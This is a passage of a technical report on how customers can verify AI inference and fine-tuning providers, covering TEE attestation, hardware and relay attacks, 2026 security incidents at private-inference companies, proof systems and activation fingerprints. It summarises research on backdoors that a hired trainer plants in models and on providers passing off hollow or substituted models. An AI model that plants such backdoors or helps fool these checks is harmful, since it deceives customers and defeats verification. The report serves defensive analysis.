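A developer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify which tests they require. The choice of tests also limits how much the results can show.

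Imamura argues that a TEE slows an audit by a constant factor, plus the time for attestation, and so would require far less computation than a cryptographic proof of the same work, but he reports no measurements of this overhead. His prototype runs a syntax check and a security scanner on Python code in an older type of Intel TEE and produces the signed result. The prototype shows that the audit statement is feasible for small programs, but the audit of a large model's weights remains a design.

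### Public logs of approved software

Open source code reassures the customer only if the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever builds the program could add a hidden function. They recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file and can compare it with the published one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the design as part of the company's research to protect model weights and users' data.

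A provider might still publish harmless software for reviewers and approve a different version for one targeted customer. Transparency logs make this harder. They are public lists of approved software that the operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without detection. They typically use a Merkle tree, so a single root hash represents the whole history.

The operator could still show different lists to different people. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), customers can detect this only with help from others, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare their copies. Some systems instead run the log in a TEE. Either way, a log is useful only if it contains every relevant release and somebody examines the entries.

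Apple built its service for running AI requests from its devices around such a log. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that nobody but the user could read the data, not even Apple. According to a passage of Apple's text that ComputerBase reproduces, the user's device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. A server running a secret version of the software for one user would therefore fail the check, and outside researchers could see any version that was logged.

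Apple originally made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees in this arrangement, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The log makes misconduct easier to discover, but users still rely on Apple for both the service and the evidence about it.

In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the most sensitive components need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key is not enough to deceive the user's device. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware in the fleet and promises to publish all the software as compiled programs. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept.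 It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

### What a passed check proves

If the hardware works as intended, a passed check proves that a genuine processor started software with a particular measurement in a TEE, and that this software holds the key to the customer's connection. A commitment such as Tinfoil's lets the check also identify the weights, and property attestation ties a result to particular data and a particular operation.

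*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation establishes which code is running, but that the customer needs audited source code to know what this code does. A passed check therefore does not prove that the software is harmless. A program that stores every prompt still has a valid measurement, and weights with a backdoor still have a valid hash. Attestation supports a promise of zero data retention only if someone has examined the program and found that it keeps nothing.

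The customer must still trust several parties:

- The makers of the processor and the GPU have to keep their signing keys secret and design the isolation correctly.
- Reviewers have to find the faults in the approved software, and whoever maintains the list of approved versions has to remove those with known flaws. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as this list is current.
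- The author of the checking program has to get every comparison right. A customer that relies on an outside verification service also trusts the company behind it.
- On some servers with several GPUs, the provider's own software controls how data moves between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer on a B300 server can verify each GPU but not this software or the routes it sets up.

The usual guarantees also exclude physical attacks on the machine, and researchers have shown that someone with access to the hardware can extract attestation keys. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company with no reason to cheat host the machines that issue audit statements. Attestation is attractive for dealing with strangers because it does not depend on the provider's name or reputation, but an anonymous provider that owns its machines has the physical access needed for these attacks.

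## How has attestation failed in practice?

Researchers have defeated attestation by tampering with the hardware, but the 2026 break-ins at two companies that sell attested AI services exploited ordinary faults in software and settings. Each failure began with a false assumption: that nobody tampers with the machine, that the attestation report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection, that the approved software is safe, or that the provider has turned the protection on.

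### Owners with physical access

A TEE encrypts the data it keeps in memory. Intel's early TEEs, on personal computers, could encrypt up to 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of their safeguards to protect as much as a terabyte on servers, and AMD's server chips lack those safeguards too. Both companies' server chips encrypt the same data the same way each time, so someone who can watch the memory can see when a value repeats.

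*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weakness is cheap to exploit. Earlier researchers had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts. They extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server had all its security updates. With that key they could sign a valid report for any software on any processor, including software running with no protection. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, an open-source toolkit for running programs in TEEs, then passed the checks while running outside any TEE. One was a chat interface for a language model, so a customer could have completed every check and still sent its prompts to a machine whose owner could read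 them.

The equipment only has to be bought once, and a single key can be used to attest any number of machines, so the cost would do little to deter a large provider. One compromised machine can also endanger a whole network. Secret, a blockchain for confidential contracts, kept the same master key in the TEE of every machine that validated its transactions, and Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking one machine. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from the operator's software.

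The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a later attack that uses equipment costing less than $200. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief access to the machine. TEE.fail could only read data, but DDRop also interferes with what the memory stores. It exploits another missing safeguard, since the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value. On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's private memory, though only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote a launch measurement, which would let an attacker's virtual machine pass as an approved one.

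Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope because they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators control access. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing chips with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect, but it does not help customers who chose attestation because they did not want to trust the operator.

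Defenders have therefore tried to prove where a chip is. Flashbots, a research organisation in the Ethereum blockchain community, points out that an attestation report contains no evidence of location, so an operator can produce a valid report from a server in a basement.

One remedy is a list of individual processors in vetted buildings, so that customers can refuse all others. A cloud company could also confirm that a machine is its own, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement of this kind for Intel's or AMD's TEEs. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses to vouch for a machine's location, so it does not need the cloud company's support.

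Phala responded to the 2025 attack by working with Intel and other TEE operators to make Proof of Cloud an industry standard, and promised to detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. It told customers they did not need to do anything, although its technical guide and its integrations with the three largest clouds were not yet available. Location checks can exclude a server in someone's basement, but customers must then trust whoever vouches for the building and the people who work there, which brings back some of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace.

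### Reports from the wrong machine

A genuine report can describe a different machine from the one that will receive the customer's data. The hospital in the earlier example guarded against this by checking that the report contained the key used for its connection. Many services do something similar with attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

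SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which the customer's program verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a malicious one without the customer noticing. The protocol mainly checks whether the software is intact and does little to establish where the server is. The flaw affects real systems, including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

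A working group on attested connections at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is adding formal verification to its standards work. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a design has the promised properties. This should expose such gaps before companies build on a standard, but customers would still have to trust the chip's maker.

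Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a related fault in Meta's system, found before launch. The server's report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, then reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere to collect users' messages. Such a break-in would normally expose only a single session.

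Meta now includes a random value from the connection in every attestation report. Such a value does not by itself stop an attacker who relays a new report in real time. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

### Approved software with gaps

Even a genuine report from the right machine covers only what the hardware measured. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's servers loaded some settings after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that recorded every message, and the report would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's devices to its operating system, and a dishonest operator could have used this omission to gain access to protected memory. Finally, the check relied on the firmware itself to report which security updates it had, so a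 vulnerable machine could pass as up to date.

Meta now rejects dangerous settings, verifies the device tables at start-up and reads the update level from a certificate signed by AMD. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partially before launch. It left eight minor ones open and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE, and thinks other companies are likely to repeat them.

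Evidence from other services supports this expectation. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an earlier audit by Kang's research group, *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, which found nine recurring classes of failure across six attested AI systems. A check could pass when the model was not the expected one, when nobody had verified the settings for generating text, or when there was no evidence that the attested processor and GPU had worked on the same request. A provider could exploit such gaps to substitute a model without attacking the hardware. Hashes like those in Tinfoil's design address the first two gaps if the customer's program compares them with the right values.

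Other gaps lie outside the TEE. Venice, a reseller, offers encrypted chats with models that run in other companies' TEEs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw that the security researcher KTibow reported in this service. Each request carried the key for encrypting the answer outside its encrypted part, and Venice's server handled that key. An insider at Venice or an intruder could therefore have read the answers even if the TEE encrypted them exactly as its code required.

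### Protection left off and flawed code inside

In November 2026 Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, disclosed that an attacker had been able to read customers' requests. Kang notes that the hardware had worked as designed. According to Miller, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study.

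Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of its customers' traffic passed through software in a development bypass mode. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) found in August that a gateway Phala operated for Venice ran a development version of dstack. The gateway also assembled its program at start-up, partly from stored files, instead of running a fixed program whose exact code the hardware had measured. There is no evidence that this gateway was the server in the November incident. Customers can refuse development versions only if the list of approved measurements excludes them.

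Phala had suffered a different break-in earlier in the year. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that a flaw in its cloud service let an attacker alter some customers' protected virtual machines and possibly read secrets stored in their settings. The first confirmed change came late on 31 May, and Phala learned of the attack about 16 hours later, when a customer reported something odd. It fixed the flaw within an hour, stopped the affected machines and advised their owners to replace the machines and the secrets.

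NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a breach that happened with the protection on. NEAR AI, another seller of private inference, ran its models inside the TEE using SGLang, an open-source program. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to gain control of one server, and on 8 November could have observed the requests on it, including those in confidential mode.

The intruder also reached systems outside the TEE and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The breach exposed chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system, along with two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored private conversations or uploaded files. It replaced its credentials, installed a fix on every server and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. The company acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from a machine's operator,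 but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

NEAR AI's report attributes the break-in to SGLang, but Miller also faults NEAR AI's own work. The vulnerable function was meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one, and a second flaw, in the company's own proxy, left the function open to outsiders. One reviewer noticed the missing password, which anyone could have found because the code and settings were public.

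### Audits, bounties and proofs

That reviewer was teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July. Miller reports that in August teemoon noted that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September it added that only the proxy separated them from outside requests. It missed the flaw in the proxy and did not realise that one of the functions could run an intruder's code. Using public code and attestation evidence, teemoon had found part of the problem months before the break-in, but this did not prevent it.

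Professional audits go deeper, as the 28 findings at WhatsApp suggest, but they are rare among smaller providers. Miller reports only one for the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, a 2025 audit of dstack by zkSecurity. An audit also covers a particular version, and a later update or settings change can introduce a new fault.

Several reviews of the same code offer less protection than they would if reviewers' mistakes were independent. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. If each review had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But reviewers often look in the same places and overlook the same problems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) warns that auditors can miss the same faults even if they share no tools or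 other components.

Most customers cannot judge an audit, so a published rating may be more useful to them. *Is private inference real yet* places Tinfoil at Stage 1 because an audit confirmed that none of the attested settings the operator controls affect the path of a prompt. It places models from the provider Chutes, resold through RedPill, at Stage 0. Their attestation shows neither the GPU's evidence nor a hash of the configuration, so outsiders cannot verify which code is running.

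A bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a security flaw, would give volunteers a reason to follow up a suspicion such as teemoon's. Miller knows of no private-inference provider whose bounty covers this software. Bounties are cheap because the provider pays only for results. But an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety, since perhaps nobody competent has looked.

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of faults in the software itself. A computer-checked proof covers every possible run of a program, within stated assumptions, whereas an auditor can examine only some runs. Kang and his collaborators have built two prototypes that apply formal verification to zero data retention.

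The first, Verity, is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. The proofs show that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. Without the first guarantee, data left in memory that the server reuses between requests, such as part of one patient's medical record, could influence the answer to the next customer.

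The second prototype, Bastion, uses an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. Its proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the supported Llama 2 7B layout. Bastion therefore supports a promise not to keep data but does not show which model is running.

Both models are tiny beside the trillion-weight models that commercial providers serve, and llama2.c is far simpler than a program like SGLang, which must divide many customers' requests among several GPUs. GPU code is also difficult to verify. Much of it consists of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that the kernel-checking tool TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed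 38 bugs. For now, a customer of a large model can expect proofs for parts of the service at most. Even a complete proof would not have protected Phala's customers, because the server that handled their requests was in developer mode.

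## Can a model's answers be verified without trusting the provider's hardware?

A customer can check the calculation behind a language model's answer instead of trusting the machine that performed it. The provider can attach a mathematical proof that the calculation was done correctly, someone else who has the weights can repeat it, or several providers can run it and let a referee settle any disagreement. In principle, none of these checks needs a TEE.

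### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a customer that the provider did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. For a model with secret weights, it works as follows:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a hash commitment to the weights.
2. The customer sends a prompt. Both sides also fix the random numbers that decide between likely tokens, so that each prompt has only one correct answer.
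3. The provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results.
4. It commits to these results and computes a proof that each one follows from those before it under the committed weights.
5. The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment. This takes seconds and does not require the weights.

The check is fast because the customer tests only one random point. The provider encodes its intermediate results as polynomials and commits to them, and the customer then picks the point and tests an equation between the polynomials there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws its points from about 2^124 values, so a false equation between polynomials of degree one million would pass with a probability below one in 10^31. The encoding spreads a single wrong number over almost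 every point, whereas an ordinary spot check finds the error only if it samples that number.

These proofs work with whole numbers, but GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds fractions at every step. The provider therefore has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve the converted version, which gives slightly different answers. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and the converted model's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Exam scores changed less, with two converted models from the later Qwen3 series staying within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a mathematics test.

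### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM was among the first systems to produce such proofs for large language models. Its developers reported that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran the public code on a different graphics card and took about 25 minutes to prove 32 layers. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so proving each pass separately for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days at 803 seconds per pass.

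*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving the finished answer as a whole. Once every token is known, the proof only has to show that the model would have chosen each token after the ones before it. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve has run on Google's Gemma 3 and on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reached 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines shared the work. Short texts take more time per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads with the smallest GPT-2 and found that 16 tokens took 104 seconds, and that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8.

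Two newer systems handle much larger models. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a text of 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each such proof costs 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it is suitable only for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. It has proved Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. By default, however, a FlashProve proof covers only the last token of a text, and it does not check random sampling.

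| System | Model | Tokens per minute on one machine | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | about 2,700 | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 6,700 | Yes |

The machines and the lengths of text differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU service needs to read the same text. That makes it practical for a provider to prove selected answers, but not all of them.

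Song also points out that if a provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and proves the whole-number version afterwards, the two versions sometimes choose different tokens, which leaves an honest provider without a valid proof. Each refusal to give a proof would also leak a little about the hidden computation. FlashProve-Next, Song's own design, instead proves randomly chosen pieces of the floating-point computation that the provider served, and allows each piece the rounding error of a single operation.

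This saves work, but with the default settings a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass every time. Song chose this limit because common cheats, such as serving a smaller model, make nearly every piece of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6-fold. The design is also far from commercial scale, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

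### Valid proofs from hollow models

Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the committed weights belong to a model worth paying for. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, showed that a provider can declare a large architecture and fill it with weights that leave most of it idle. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, adds its result to its input, so a layer that computes only zeros changes nothing. The provider can then charge customers for the large model while answering them with the small model hidden inside it. The proof is still valid because the large model, with these weights, would give exactly the same answers.

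Gong and colleagues tested a small model inside an architecture twice as deep and twice as wide. It took no longer to serve than the small model alone, while a genuine model of the declared size took 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Proving an answer took about as much computation as it did for the genuine large model. Because a proof takes dozens of times as much computation as the answer, a provider that had to prove every answer would save only a small part of its total computation. Passing off the small model as the large one is therefore worthwhile only if customers rarely ask for proofs.

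The conference reviewers who accepted Gong and colleagues' paper doubted that providers have much reason to misstate a model's size, because customers care more about the quality of answers than the number of weights. A much smaller model than the one declared would give noticeably different answers, and a slightly smaller one would save the provider little. This objection is convincing where customers test a model before they buy it, but weaker where prices or regulations depend on the declared size, which the paper gives as a motive.

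The gap does not exist for an openly published model, because anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. For secret weights, the provider could also prove that its weight matrices are not all zero, but Gong and colleagues explain that this adds considerable overhead and that other weights that do nothing could still pass the check.

A better solution is to link the commitment to measured quality. An auditor tests the committed weights and publishes the scores, and each later proof shows that an answer came from those weights. Imamura's audit statements, described earlier, make this link with hardware attestation. A customer who knows how well the model performs no longer needs to know how many weights it has. Gong and colleagues also suggest running the model in a TEE. This could show that the provider performed the full computation, which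 would remove the saving from using hollow weights, but the customer would still get a small model's answers.

### Recomputation and activation fingerprints

If the weights are public, a checker can rerun the model on the provider's answer. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the provider has to produce one token at a time and read the weights from memory for each, while the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation.

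As with log probabilities, the checker's numbers will usually differ slightly from the provider's, because their machines add and round in different orders. *DiFR* (2025) explains that special software can remove this variation if the model, the program and the type of chip stay the same. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. The checker can then test whether the two results are equal. But providers use many kinds of chips, so a general check has to tolerate small differences.

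*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint for verifying a model's answers without trusting the provider's hardware. The fingerprint uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer.

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations of the last layer and selects the 128 largest. Large values are the least affected by rounding, whereas a small one may be the difference between two nearly equal numbers and consist mostly of rounding error.
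2. The provider constructs a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions and sends its coefficients to the checker. They take up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations.
3. The checker recomputes the activations in one pass and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

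In the tests, this limit separated honest from dishonest runs by a wide margin.

| What differed between provider and checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software | at most 28 |
| The provider added a hidden instruction to the prompt | at least 67 |
| The provider used a different model | at least 125 |

For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking an answer took 81 milliseconds. INTELLECT-2 was trained partly on strangers' computers, and its developers used TOPLOC to check that work. The checkers picked fingerprints at random, rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work.

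The margin is much smaller for quantisation to 8 bits, which Ong and colleagues expect to detect reliably only if provider and checker use the same hardware and software. A fingerprint also shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it produced it. A provider could generate the text with a cheaper model and then run the right model over it in a single fast pass. Slight changes to the prompt or the weights are also hard to detect.

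A checker can reduce its work further by examining only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the activations, then reveal those along a path through the model and the weights connecting them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic guarantees with an assumption that different models produce clearly different activations.

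### Proving only a sample of requests

Customers of a closed model cannot recompute its answers, because they have neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the provider recompute the answers to only a few requests and prove the results.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model at full precision.
2. For every request, it records the scores from which it chose each token and sends the customer a hash of them with the answer. The record takes about a kilobyte per token.
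3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After each answer, it identifies itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request at full precision and proves how far the recorded scores are from the new ones. The rerun has to use the same tokens, because a single different token would change everything after it.

The distance ranges from 0, when the model gives every token the same probability in both runs, to 1, when the runs have no likely token in common. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider honestly served the model at 16 bits. The share rose to 1.7% at 8 bits and to 11% when the provider substituted a model with 8 billion weights. The auditor flags a request if the distance exceeds the threshold for too many of its tokens.

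Across the models and tasks tested, this rule caught 42–99% of requests served by a substitute model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those served at 8 bits. Even a low detection rate can expose a provider over many audits. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit detects 1% of the cheating it checks. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At a detection rate of 42%, about 70 audits give the same 95% chance.

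The auditor should not accuse a provider after a single flagged request, so Guo and colleagues allow three flagged requests in 3,000 daily audits. The cheating provider in the example would exceed this limit on at least 30% of days, and almost certainly at least once within a month. No honest request failed in their tests, so they used a statistical model of rare events to estimate that an audit flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000.

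Recording the scores reduces a provider's throughput by 0.3–1.0%, but an audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. At 400 times, 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That is negligible for a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day, but it is twelve times a day's workload for a host that serves 100,000.

The IMMACULATE prototype still relies on trusted hardware, because it produces its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave. Using zero-knowledge proofs instead would make each audit take more computation. The statistics hold only if the provider cannot recognise the auditor before it answers. As with hollow models, the published hash does not show that the committed model is as good as advertised.

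### Refereed delegation

A customer can give the same job to several providers and compare the results. If the results match, the customer accepts the answer; otherwise, a referee has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole job. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to do this for ordinary computer programs. Its method guarantees the correct answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

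Suppose a job has a million steps, and providers A and B return different results. Each has hashed the state of its program after every step. Their hashes agree at step 0 because they started from the same state, but disagree at step 1,000,000. B made its first error at step 700,001, but the referee does not know this yet. The referee asks both providers for their hashes at step 500,000, then keeps halving the range that contains the first disagreement.

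| Round | Step the referee asks about | Hashes | First disagreement lies between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | same | 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | different | 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | same | 625,000 and 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | same | 687,500 and 750,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| about 20 | 700,000 | same | 700,000 and 700,001 |

Twenty halvings are enough because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and a job twice as long needs only one more round. The referee then asks for the full state at step 700,000, checks it against the hash both providers agree on, and performs the next step itself. The result matches A's hash but not B's. Lying about earlier hashes would not help B, because any record that begins with the correct state and ends with a wrong one must contain at least one wrong step.

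*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI models, for both inference and training. A model's training state takes up many gigabytes, and hashing it after every step would be slow, so *Verde* replaces the binary search with batches of checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, a job of a million steps needs three rounds, because 100³ is a million. The providers rerun only about 1.1% of the job to produce the additional hashes.

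A single step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde also compares the hashes of each operation within the disputed step, such as a matrix multiplication, and finds the first one on which the providers differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can decide from the model's description and the earlier hashes. The referee has to recalculate the operation only if they agree on the inputs but not on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

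The method requires **bitwise reproducible** arithmetic, so honest providers must get exactly the same bits. Otherwise, two honest providers with different GPUs would disagree and the referee would rule against one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions within each sum but still calculates different sums in parallel. On data-centre GPUs, it made inference take 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas providers serve large models at 16 bits or fewer on several GPUs.

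*TAO* (2025) avoids this requirement by allowing each operation a limited rounding error, so providers can keep their usual software. A dishonest provider can then make changes within that limit.

For a job on the larger Llama model, refereed delegation with two providers and RepOps takes about four times as much compute as running the job once with ordinary software. Arun and colleagues compared this with cryptographic proofs that take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the job itself. Sable has since reduced that overhead to about 50 times for open models, so the gap between proofs and refereed delegation has shrunk from thousands of times to roughly ten.

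If all the providers are dishonest, the customer accepts a wrong answer. If each of three providers had an independent 10% chance of cheating, all three would cheat on one job in a thousand. But providers that rent machines in the same data centre may fail together, and a single company posing as three could return the same false answer three times without causing a dispute. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay providers for the duplicate work and for taking part in disputes.

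### Cost, secrecy and trust

| Method | Cost | Who has the weights | Whom the customer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 40–90 times the computation in the fastest systems | The provider | Whoever links the commitment to the advertised model |
| Recomputation with TOPLOC | A short fingerprint and one fast pass per check | The provider and the checker | The checker |
| Sampled proofs with IMMACULATE | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the usual time per audited request | The provider | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel |
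| Refereed delegation with Verde | About four times the computation with two providers | All the providers | The referee and at least one provider |

For an open model, recomputation is by far the cheapest method, and a customer with a suitable machine can do it without trusting anyone else. It works equally well on an anonymous provider, because the check depends only on whether the fingerprint matches. Refereed delegation suits customers who cannot run the model even once, but they need some assurance that the providers are separate parties. The maker of a closed model will not give its weights to outside checkers or competing providers, so the remaining option is proofs of selected answers.

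All four methods check the answer, but they don't keep the prompt secret from the provider. A customer with confidential data still needs a TEE, or a provider it has other reasons to trust.

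## How can a customer check that fine-tuning was done as agreed?

A fine-tuned model answers differently from the original, but the customer cannot tell from the answers alone whether the provider used all the data, made the agreed number of passes over it or added something of its own. Checking a training job is also harder than checking an answer. In each training step, the provider runs a batch of examples through the model, works backwards to calculate gradients (numbers that show how changing each weight would affect the error) and adjusts the weights slightly. A job can take thousands of steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced.

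### Why testing the finished model is not enough

A customer can test the finished model on examples withheld from the provider. This reveals poor performance but cannot rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a hired trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

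Their first construction works for any such model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the honest one unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the trainer wants. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The theorem assumes that the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, and that forging signatures is infeasible, which internet security also depends on.

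The second construction defeats even a tester with the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower group of training methods, which generate random features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The trainer can use the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Neither result means every backdoor is undetectable, and the second does not cover the usual ways of fine-tuning large language models. But a customer with only API access to a fine-tuned model is in the position the first result describes. Goldwasser and colleagues consider their findings decisive evidence against the current ways of holding a hired trainer accountable.

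The customer therefore needs evidence about the training itself, including the random numbers that fine-tuning programs use to shuffle the examples and often to set the starting values of newly added weights. The two sides can agree in advance on a seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices.

### Proof-of-learning and its refutation

Jia and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, proof-of-learning, in 2021. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The provider saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. With each checkpoint it stores the settings, the list of examples it used and cryptographic signatures of those examples. To check a stretch of training, the customer loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the result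 with the next checkpoint.

Because of the rounding differences between machines, the two results rarely match exactly, so the customer has to accept any checkpoint that comes close enough. Another research group in 2022 and the inventors in 2023 demonstrated practical attacks that exploit this tolerance. The inventors also acknowledged that nobody could yet formally prove such a check robust. The customer would also need the weights and enough hardware to train the model, which rules the method out for proprietary models.

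### Test phrases in the customer's data

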